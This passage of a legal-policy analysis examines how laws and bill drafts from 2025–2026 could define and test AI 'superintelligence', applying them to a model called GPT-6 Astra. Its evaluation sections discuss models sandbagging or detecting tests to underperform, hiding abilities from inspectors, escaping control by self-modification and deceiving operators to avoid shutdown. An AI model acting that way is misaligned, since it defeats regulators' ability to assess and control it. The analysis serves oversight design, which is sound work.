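These estimates can be hard to check. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified that a former construction worker could work as a bench assembler or a sorter, and that the country had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs. She had relied partly on her own surveys, which she refused to hand over. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that this refusal did not automatically make her evidence inadequate.

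Another problem is that experts use a standard list of jobs, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, that the Department of Labor last updated in 1991. It includes addressers, who write addresses on envelopes by hand or typewriter. A claimant could lose benefits because they can do a job that has nearly disappeared.

The law doesn't set a number for "significant" either. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that 1,680 jobs nationwide were too few (*Beltran v. Astrue*, 2012) and that 25,000 were enough, though it considered the latter a close call (*Gutierrez v. Commissioner*, 2014). Lawyers can only guess how the court would rule on a number between those two.

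The agency holds hundreds of thousands of hearings on disputed claims in a typical year. It can get through them because an expert who thinks the claimant can work has to name only a few suitable jobs, rather than check every job in the economy.

### "Substantially all"

Some tax-free company mergers in the United States require one company to acquire "substantially all" of another's property. For companies that want a ruling before they go ahead, the Internal Revenue Service's Revenue Procedure 77-37, from 1977, requires the transfer to include at least 90% of the value of the net assets and at least 70% of the value of the gross assets. A company without debts must meet the 90% figure for all its assets, because its net and gross values are equal. A company with large debts can hold back more of its property to pay them.

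Courts don't have to use these figures, and their decisions vary widely. In *James Armour v. Commissioner* (1964), 51% of a company's assets counted as "substantially all" because they included everything essential to running the business, but in *National Bank of Commerce of Norfolk v. United States* (1958), 81% was not enough.

Company law has a similar problem. In Delaware, directors need shareholders' approval to sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets. In *Katz v. Bregman* (1981), a court applied this rule to the sale of about 51% of a company's assets. In *Hollinger v. Hollinger International* (2004), a judge of the same court did not apply it to the sale of newspapers that made up a little over half of a company's value. He wrote that a fair equivalent of "substantially all" would be "essentially everything".

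A judge who followed *Hollinger* would take the *Statement*'s "essentially all" almost literally, so a system that did half of all cognitive tasks would fall far short. One who followed *James Armour* might instead look for the tasks essential to the law's purpose. If that purpose is to prevent a loss of control, these could be AI research, hacking and persuasion, and failures at poetry or tax returns might not matter.

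The tax figures still prevent many disputes, because a company can plan its merger to meet them without having to find out what a judge thinks. They work as a safe harbour, so a company takes a risk only if its merger falls outside them.

### What the clause in the *Statement* lacks

| Test | Human baseline | Activity | Who decides | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK driving standard | Careful and competent drivers | Driving | Secretary of State | None |
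| Regulation 157 | A simulated driver | Lane keeping | Type-approval authority | Reaction times and braking rates |
| Patents | Person of ordinary skill | Making one invention | Examiner, then judges or a jury | None |
| Disability benefits | Demands of existing jobs | Work available in significant numbers | Administrative law judge | Job estimates, but no fixed threshold |
| "Substantially all" in tax law | None | Transferring assets | Tax service, then courts | 90% and 70% in guidance |
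| The *Statement* | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody named | None |

For every working test in the table, it is clear who decides whether the standard has been met. This is the easiest feature to add to a definition of superintelligence, since a law could name an agency or set up a panel like the one in OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft.

A numerical standard is useful but not necessary. Patent judges have decided cases without one for decades because they can hear experts and give reasons, and the losing side can appeal. Numbers matter more to officials who must decide quickly and consistently. That is why Regulation 157 includes reaction times, and why the lack of a threshold for "significant numbers" causes problems in disability hearings.

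A legal test for superintelligence would need a different human baseline, because none of these tests requires anyone to outperform all humans. The law usually uses an ordinary or careful person as the standard, whom a witness can describe from experience. Sometimes, as in patent cases, it imagines a person who knows more than anyone alive, but a court can find out what that person knows by reading earlier patents and papers. There is no such record of what the best human could do at every cognitive task.

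The hardest problem is the number of activities that a legal test for superintelligence would have to cover. Driving is a single activity, and each patent case concerns a particular invention. The disability test covers the whole economy, but a few suitable jobs are enough to show that someone can work. To show that a system outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, a prosecutor would need evidence about nearly all of them. Asset valuers have a total from which to calculate 90%, but there is no agreed total for cognitive tasks.

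A legislator could make this more manageable by borrowing from the disability test. Once an inspector had shown that a system outperformed people on a reasonable sample of tasks, the developer would have to name types of jobs that exist in significant numbers and that people still do better. The developer knows the system best, and a few examples are much easier to argue about than every cognitive task. Such a rule would suit a licensing system better than a criminal trial, where the prosecution normally has to prove the offence. US courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair notice of what it forbids.

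### Choosing the tasks and the people

A ban on superintelligence might define "essentially all" tasks as 95% of a published list. An inspector testing a finished model should draw tasks from the list at random after the developer has stopped changing the model, so that the developer can't train it on the tasks she picks.

If she draws 59 tasks and the system beats people at all of them, she can be 95% confident that it would do so on at least 95% of the list, because

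$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

If it loses one task, she needs a sample of 93 to reach the same confidence, and if it loses two she needs 124.

The test fails to identify many superintelligent systems. A system that would win 98% of the tasks on the list exceeds the 95% threshold, yet it has a 70% chance of losing at least one of the 59. The inspector could reverse the burden of proof and make the developer show that the system is below 95%. The developer would then need at least seven losses in 59 tasks. With one to six losses, neither side can prove its case, so the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

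She also needs to choose which people to compare the system with. Following the Dutch approach to driving, she could choose people with a qualification, such as a licence to practise law, wherever one exists. For other tasks, she could set the level of skill as patent judges do, based on the education and experience of people who do the work.

Testing 300 qualified people on each of the 59 tasks would cost about $2.3 million at ARC Prize's rates, which a regulator could afford. But even if the system beat everyone tested, the regulator could conclude only that few members of each profession would do better than the system.

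### Getting the system to show its full ability

A carmaker wants its system to pass the driving test and so presents it at its best, whereas a developer facing a ban wants its system to fail. The developer could supply a poor harness or a small budget, or train the model to do badly on certain tasks. The model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform without being told to.

Disability law already addresses this incentive, because claimants benefit from appearing less able than they are. A claimant's own account of pain or other symptoms isn't enough to prove disability. The agency also requires medical evidence, and it can send the claimant to a doctor it chooses.

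The inspector could treat a developer similarly. Her own engineers could run the model with the best available harness and train it further on the kinds of tasks it failed. She could compare the results with the developer's records of how its staff use the model. If the model fails at bookkeeping in the test but has done the company's accounts since March, the records are better evidence than the test.

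This requires the developer to keep records and hand them over. Similarly, the new UN driving rules require vehicles to store safety-relevant data for oversight and manufacturers to keep reporting on performance. If a developer has deleted its logs, the law could let the inspector assume they were unfavorable to the developer, much as a civil court may when a party destroys evidence.

Even so, the inspector may not see everything the model can do. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The cars had passed the official tests and had been on sale for years. An AI system that hides an ability could be harder to catch, because the inspector may not know which ability to look for.

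### Judging a system before training

Most existing tests would not help an inspector decide whether a company may *begin* training, because they assess things that already exist. Type approval starts with a built vehicle, and a patent examiner reads a description of an existing invention.

The disability test includes a forecast. The claimant's condition must have lasted, or be likely to last, at least twelve months, unless it is likely to end in death. A doctor can often predict this because many earlier patients had the same condition. An inspector forecasting an AI model's performance has only a few earlier models as evidence, and the developer has probably changed the training method since the last one. A limit on the computing power used in training would not require a forecast, but it would not compare the model with people either.

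Testing the model at intervals during training seems more promising. The inspector would have to stop training before the model crossed the line, so she would need to know how much it could improve between tests. If she expected a gain of up to 15 percentage points, she would have to stop at 80% to keep the model below 95%.

The inspector would also have to allow for improvements after training ends. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from a change of harness alone. Few other tests would show such a large jump, but to guard against one, she would have to stop training at about 58%. The ban would then stop systems that still do worse than people at two tasks in five, and their developers could argue strongly that the law was not meant to cover them.

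## Bills and treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026

Several bills from 2025 and 2026 define superintelligence, most of them by comparing AI with humans. But their enforceable provisions mostly depend on other criteria, such as the computing power used in training or a list of dangerous abilities.

### A definition without a penalty

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the US Senate. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and advise Congress on how to regulate them. An AI counts as artificial superintelligence only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

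- it lets a device or software work "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives;
- it lets the device or software "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks";
- it potentially lets the device or software change its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, with substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

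The second characteristic sets a low threshold, because an AI only has to match humans to meet it. By itself, it describes AGI in the usual sense, so superintelligence in this bill is roughly AGI that can also work alone for a long time and may be able to escape control by modifying itself. The bill doesn't specify which humans or tasks to use for the comparison.

That vagueness does little harm because the bill would not fine anyone for building superintelligence. The term appears only in instructions to the testing programme, which must help Congress assess whether AI systems could become superintelligent and propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation. Fines of at least $1 million a day apply to developers who refuse to take part in the programme or hand over information, and to anyone who deploys an advanced system without meeting these duties. An "advanced"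 system is one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The tests estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", such as a loss of control. They don't compare AI with people either. The bill's definition of loss of control is so broad that it includes any system behaving contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot that writes 150 words when asked for 100. This definition is tolerable because the programme produces reports, but it would be terrible in a criminal law.

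In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee responsible for S 2938, became a cosponsor of the bill. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that her support might be enough for the committee to consider it, although opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

### Counting operations

A limit on computing power is much easier for an inspector to apply than a comparison with humans. If a developer uses *N* chips that can each perform *r* operations per second, keeps them busy for a fraction *u* of the time and trains for *t* seconds, the total is

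$$C=N\,r\,u\,t$$

Suppose a data centre has 50,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and uses 40% of that capacity. It performs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 58 days. An inspector can do this calculation before training begins. Under S. 2938 a developer has duties once it takes "steps to initiate a training run", so the inspector wouldn't have to wait for a finished system.

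The number is still open to dispute. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and then uses its answers to train a small model with 10<sup>25</sup>. The small model may have learned much of what the large one can do, but it stays below the limit unless the large model's training counts too. The bill doesn't address this case. A limit on training also doesn't account for later improvements to the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

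The limit also becomes less strict as training methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach the same ability halved each year, a system that once required 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need only about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> after four years. The Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress passes a resolution approving it. This protects companies from sudden changes, but Congress could easily fall several years behind.

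The treaty draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from superintelligence, relies more heavily on limits of this kind. Because it presumes that unauthorised development beyond them is aimed at superintelligence, inspectors don't have to show that the system would outperform anyone. But the treaty would also stop large training runs that would never lead to superintelligence. Countries might accept this if they thought the danger was great enough, but a criminal court would probably be more reluctant to convict an engineer on a presumption.

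### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that accompanied their announcement of 3 September 2026, describes two kinds of system that the ban would cover. The first can "match or exceed" people at cognitive work "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. The second can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

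The first part closely resembles the second characteristic in S. 2938 but is broader in two ways. It replaces "most" with "a broad range", and it no longer requires a system to be autonomous or able to modify itself as well. Matching human performance, which was one of several requirements in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, was enough for a permanent ban in the new summary.

That wording would have banned AGI in most senses of the term. Genewein and colleagues, for example, place AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and a system at that level matches humans across a broad range of tasks. Readers of the press release may not have noticed, because the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence". On the same day, the sponsors had published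 one description that included matching humans and another that didn't. Neither could be compared with the bill's official wording because, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted, the full text was not yet out.

Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, S. 5493 in the Senate, on 23 September. That day's release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that can destroy or disempower humanity. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, also uses the word "exceeds".

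Suppose there are 100 domains, and a generalist system exceeds humans in 30, matches them in 40 and is behind in 30. It meets the first wording because it matches or exceeds humans in 70 domains, but it fails the second because it exceeds them in only 30. A more specialised system that exceeds humans in 40 domains and is behind in 60 also fails the second wording, although 40 domains might well be "a broad range". Every system that meets the second wording also meets the first, so the change can only narrow the ban.

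| Text | Humans (*H*) | Tasks (*T*) | Share (*q*) | Margin (*m*) | Conditions (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | "human"; which ones is open | "domains or tasks"; three examples | "most" | none; matching is enough | easy modifications count; must also work autonomously |
| Summary, 3 September | "human"; which ones is open | "domains or tasks"; no list | "a broad range" | none; matching is enough | easy modifications count |
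| Release, 23 September | "human"; which ones is open | "domains"; no list | "most" | any lead, however small | empty |

The new wording still covers some systems that people call AGI. A system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter would probably also exceed humans in most domains, so the ban could prohibit the technology named in OpenAI's mission.

It also has a problem near the threshold, because it doesn't require a minimum lead. Test scores always contain some luck, so a system exactly as good as people in each of 101 domains will score slightly ahead in about half of them and slightly behind in the rest. If the luck in each domain is independent, the system has a 50% chance of appearing to exceed humans in most domains. An inspector who repeated the tests could get the opposite result, and 20 years in prison might depend on it. Requiring a margin of a few points would fix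 this, but it would also allow systems that really are slightly better than people.

### Disempowering humanity

The second part of the definition depends on whether the system has "sufficient capabilities" to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government, rather than on how its performance compares with that of humans. In the 3 September summary, "undermining" the government was enough. Removing that word was sensible, since one could accuse a program that writes false stories about an election of undermining the government.

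A system could be dangerous in this way without being better than people at anything. People have overthrown many governments, so an AI with that goal might succeed even if it were only as good at it as they were. Being bad at other tasks, such as writing poetry or preparing tax returns, would not exempt a system from the ban.

It would be hard to prove that a system could overthrow the government, because nobody can test this directly. A prosecutor would have to combine evidence of smaller abilities, such as breaking into computers and persuading people, and ask experts whether these would be enough. The experts would need to agree on how many copies of the system to assume, how much money and access it has, and how quickly anyone would notice the attempt. These are test conditions, so the definition still leaves one of the five blanks unfilled, even though it no longer uses a human comparison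 or a list of tasks.

### The precursor list

The bill's broadest provision may be its ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of them. Deployment includes a company's internal use.

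The first capacity is to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

A system is much more likely to fall under this list, where one precursor is enough, than under a definition that requires several characteristics together. If a system has an independent 20% chance of meeting each of six descriptions, it has a 74% chance of meeting at least one. S. 2938 has three requirements that must all be met, so even a system with an independent 80% chance of meeting each has only a 51% chance of meeting all three.

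Reason argues that the list covers AI already in use. The sponsors say in their release that AI models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account these models have at least two of the precursors. This is a strong objection, but it depends on what "automate" means. A script that runs experiments overnight automates part of AI research, and presumably nobody wants to ban it. A judge might conclude that the bill means automating most of the process, although the drafters did not write "most".

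"Greatly accelerate" at least suggests an experiment comparing how quickly researchers make progress with and without the system. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. But it is unclear whether twice as fast counts as "greatly" faster, and a legislator could easily have set a numerical threshold.

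The capacity to deceive humans is even broader. Any good language model can write a convincing lie on request. Unless the bill's full wording limits this precursor, for example to deceiving a model's own operators to avoid being shut down, it would cover most chatbots. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and praised the technology's potential for medical breakthroughs. A court would give some weight to that purpose, but developers would have to rely on the court's restraint. Reason points out that the criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, so a company could not safely ignore the possibility that its model has one of these traits.

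The rest of the bill works more like a licensing system. It would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Officials could review a plan without deciding whether the future system will exceed humans, but they would still need criteria for refusing it.

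The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better AI systems, and thought it might win Republican support. Such a ban would not require comparing AI with human performance across all domains. But Casar would still have to define "recursive self-improvement", which appears only once in the current bill and is not defined there, according to Reason.

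### The British bill

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, defines superintelligence without comparing it to human performance. It covers any AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overpower, replace, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police as they do their jobs.

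This definition is based on effects, so *H*, *T*, *q* and *m* have no direct role, but two of them return in a different form. The quantifier now applies to authorities instead of tasks, and the bill doesn't make clear whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or just one. If one is enough, the definition might cover an AI that helps a gang evade the police while it damages a power station, but the same AI would be far from qualifying if it had to defeat all four.

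The bill's definition also depends on a human baseline, because whether a system can defeat the police depends on how good the police are. Suppose that in a simulated attack a system gets into 12 of 20 government networks undetected. If the government then improves its defences and the same system gets into only two, it may no longer be superintelligent under the bill, even though the system itself hasn't changed. Conversely, a cut to the security budget could make a lawful product illegal.

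In a way, this is the collective reading of "all humans", because the system has to beat large organisations whose members work together and use whatever tools they have, including AI, rather than any particular person. But the comparison covers only one thing that the public cares about, whether the state can still protect people, so performance at music or bookkeeping need not be compared.

### Whether damage is easier to prove

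Proving that a system can cause serious damage is probably easier than proving that it outperforms humans at most tasks. One convincing demonstration of the damage is enough, such as a realistic simulation in which the system disables the electricity grid and locks out the people trying to restore it. To prove that a system outperforms humans in most of 100 domains, a prosecutor needs evidence from at least 51 of them.

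Under an effects-based definition, it is harder to prove that a system is not superintelligent than to prove that it is. A developer can show that its system does not exceed humans in most domains by finding enough domains in which it performs worse, but it can hardly show that no route to serious damage exists, since testers may have missed one. The effects-based definition therefore favours whoever claims that the system is dangerous, except in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must prove the danger beyond reasonable doubt.

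Courts have some experience with this kind of evidence, since experts testify about what a bomb would have done or what an enemy could have learned from a stolen document. But in those cases people usually understand the weapon or know what the document said. An expert on AI would have to estimate how a new system would perform against defenders who react to it, and much of the best evidence about those defenders would be secret.

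ControlAI's draft avoids most of these difficulties by also making earlier steps an offence. It is a crime to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop superintelligence "or facilitate the development of" it. These include activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in any of four precursor skills:

- attacking computer systems;
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions;
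- acquiring financial resources;
- developing high-risk technology, such as biological weapons.

The system must be able to exercise the skill independently, meaning any human involvement is nominal, limited to helping at the system's direction, or otherwise too slight to count as meaningful control. An improvement is material if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a "meaningful increase" in the system's capacity.

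The draft uses the earlier version of the AI system as the baseline. An inspector could test the old and new models on the same tasks under the same conditions, which is far easier than finding out what the best human can do. If the old model breaks into 20 of 100 test networks, most experts would call 60 for the new one a meaningful increase, but they might disagree about 23. The Home Secretary could publish thresholds, but the draft treats these as evidence of a material improvement, not conclusive evidence. Companies would therefore get less certainty from them than from the 90% and 70% figures in US tax guidance.

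A comparison with earlier models also sets no minimum or maximum level of skill. A very weak system may make a meaningful improvement in a precursor skill just by becoming slightly less weak, while a dangerous system that stays the same has made no improvement. The draft covers the second case separately by making it an offence to deploy or operate superintelligence and by letting the Home Secretary order restrictions on a system whose skills are approaching a dangerous level.

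The financial skill, which is the ability to get enough money or credit to acquire "infrastructure, services, personnel or other resources", could cover a lot of ordinary progress. Renting a server for a month costs very little, so an AI agent that can complete freelance projects and collect the fees could pay for it. Almost any improvement in its office work would then help it acquire resources, even if its developer only wanted to sell a better assistant.

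### Automated research and a human signature

The British draft also makes it an offence to pursue automated AI research and development. Pursuing it means trying to enable AI systems that act with "material autonomy" to do a substantial part of the research. A system has material autonomy if it determines or materially influences the research agenda, designs or methods, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

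A company could therefore stay within the law by having an employee approve every stage. Her approval is a safeguard if she reads each plan carefully and sometimes rejects one, but if she approves 500 plans in an afternoon, the research is effectively automated. The draft says that "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement doesn't prevent a system from having a precursor skill, but that rule applies only to the section on precursor skills. The section on automated research needs a similar rule.

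Other parts also need correction. The section on fines for failing to take the required precautions refers to an offence under section 13(7), but 13(7) requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment. The developers' offence is in 13(9). This mistake is easy to fix, but courts can't always correct errors in criminal law for Parliament.

### What an inspector could do without a verdict

The British draft lets inspectors and ministers apply a lower standard than criminal courts. An inspector could enter a company's premises at a reasonable time, examine its records and require access to any AI system. The inspector could also forbid the company to watch the tests or keep their contents, so that it couldn't train its next model on them. These powers would help an inspector who expects a developer to hide what its system can do, but they wouldn't solve the problem of a model that detects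 a test and underperforms.

The Home Secretary could suspend an activity after forming a reasonable belief that a company was likely to break the law and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could act even if the company had done nothing illegal, but would have to reasonably believe that a precursor skill posed, or was close to posing, a material risk to national security and that the order was necessary. The order could last six months and be renewed.

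Under these powers, nobody has to prove that a system is superintelligent before stopping work on it. That is their main advantage, and also why a company might fear them. "Approaching" a dangerous level has no threshold, so much would depend on the minister's judgement and how closely courts reviewed it. A person convicted of developing superintelligence could be imprisoned for life, and a company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A criminal court would have to apply the definitions itself before imposing these penalties.

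Some American legislators have proposed a similar power without defining superintelligence. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports on the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran put forward in July 2026. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow AI models that the government considers too dangerous, and would require the companies to build the technical means to do so in advance. A shutdown order is better suited to stopping a system that is already causing trouble, because officials can point to what it did, than to preventing the training of a new one.

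### A new name for AI in general

In September 2026 President Donald Trump gave "super intelligence" another meaning. He told the United Nations that US government documents would use it instead of "artificial intelligence" because "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* concludes from his remarks that he didn't know superintelligence already had a specific meaning in AI.

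In this usage, "super intelligence" is only a new name for AI, so the term could cover a spam filter. It involves no human baseline, list of tasks or margin over human performance. Trump also said that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", one day before Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban it. The two sides meant different things by the word, though they would also have disagreed if they had used different words.

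A bill that defines the term would largely avoid this confusion, because a court applies the definition that Congress enacted. Documents that use the term without defining it are at greater risk. If a government contract forbids a supplier to work on "super intelligence", the supplier could ask whether the ban covers only systems far beyond human ability or any AI at all. A treaty would be riskier still, because other governments might sign it with the older meaning in mind. Drafters can avoid the problem by defining it in every document or by choosing a different term.

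### Applying the clauses to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day that Sanders and Casar published their first summary. None of the bills would have applied to it at the time, but it shows how they would work on a real system. The table applies each clause to Astra as if the clause were already law, using the public evidence about the model.

| Clause | Does Astra meet it? | What decides the answer |
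|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | No | Share of tasks |
| S. 2938, advanced system | Depends on OpenAI's training records | Number of operations |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | Undecidable | Humans and tasks |
| Sanders–Casar, 3 September wording | Probably yes | Share of tasks |
| Sanders–Casar, 23 September wording | Undecidable | Humans and tasks |
| Sanders–Casar, disempowering humanity | Not shown | Test conditions |
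| Sanders–Casar, precursors | Yes on a literal reading | What "deceive" covers |
| UK draft, superintelligence | Undecidable | Test conditions and which authorities |
| UK draft, material improvement | Arguable | How much is "meaningful" |

The answer is clearest under the *Statement*'s definition, which requires a system to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Astra can hardly meet it, since it completed only 50 of the 240 freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Better tools might raise its score, but the increase would have to be enormous. Drawing plans and composing music are plainly cognitive work, and the people who did these projects were ordinary freelancers, not the best in the world.

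The same result is ambiguous when a clause sets the standard only as "human". Compared with freelancers who do this work for a living, Astra failed at 79% of the projects. But most adults can't draw architectural plans or animate an advertisement either. If researchers gave the 240 projects to a randomly chosen adult, she might well complete fewer than 50. Astra could therefore outperform the typical adult and fall far short of the professionals on the same test. S. 2938 and the 23 September release don't specify which comparison to make.

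The choice of tasks has a similar effect. If Astra does at least as well as GPT-5.5 did on GDPval's shorter office tasks, a court that used those tasks might find that it matches professionals in most domains, while one that used the Remote Labor Index would find the opposite. GDPval's score also includes ties, so it can't show by itself that a model *exceeds* professionals, which the 23 September wording requires.

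The 3 September wording is easier to meet because matching is enough and the range only has to be broad. GDPval covers 44 occupations, from lawyers to film editors, and Astra also did better than the median successful player on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3. A judge would probably not consider law, accounting, programming and games together narrow, since "a broad range" doesn't require a majority, although a defence lawyer could argue that 44 mostly digital occupations are a narrow part of human life. The first version of the ban would therefore probably have covered Astra, which OpenAI began selling on 3 September.

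To meet S. 2938's definition of superintelligence, Astra would also need to work effectively on its own for long stretches in open-ended environments, where Marcus suspects it would struggle. The requirement about changing its own functions is easier to meet, because the bill requires only that the system could "potentially" do so in ways that could "plausibly" circumvent control. Astra has written its own programs to solve games, so an expert could argue that it might also rewrite the software that restricts it, although success at games is weak evidence that a system could escape human control.

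Games and freelance projects don't show whether Astra could disempower humanity or defeat the British police. To find out, an inspector would have to test it against realistic defences, with its safeguards removed and with as many copies as an attacker could run, and the result might change with each of these conditions. The British draft would let a minister act without a final answer if he reasonably believed that one of the precursor skills was approaching a dangerous level.

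Whether Astra was a "material improvement" depends on the skill. It completed 50 freelance projects and GPT-5.5 completed about 15, which looks like a meaningful increase in the ability to earn money. An expert would first check that both models had the same time, tools and budget, because changes in those conditions explain part of the general rise in scores on that test. The expert would also have to decide whether finishing a project is evidence that the system could find a client and collect payment without human help.

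Astra qualifies most quickly under the precursor ban. It can write a false statement that people would believe, so on a literal reading of the ban it has the capacity to deceive humans. An inspector could confirm this in a few minutes, but she would get the same result for much weaker models that nobody regards as superintelligent.
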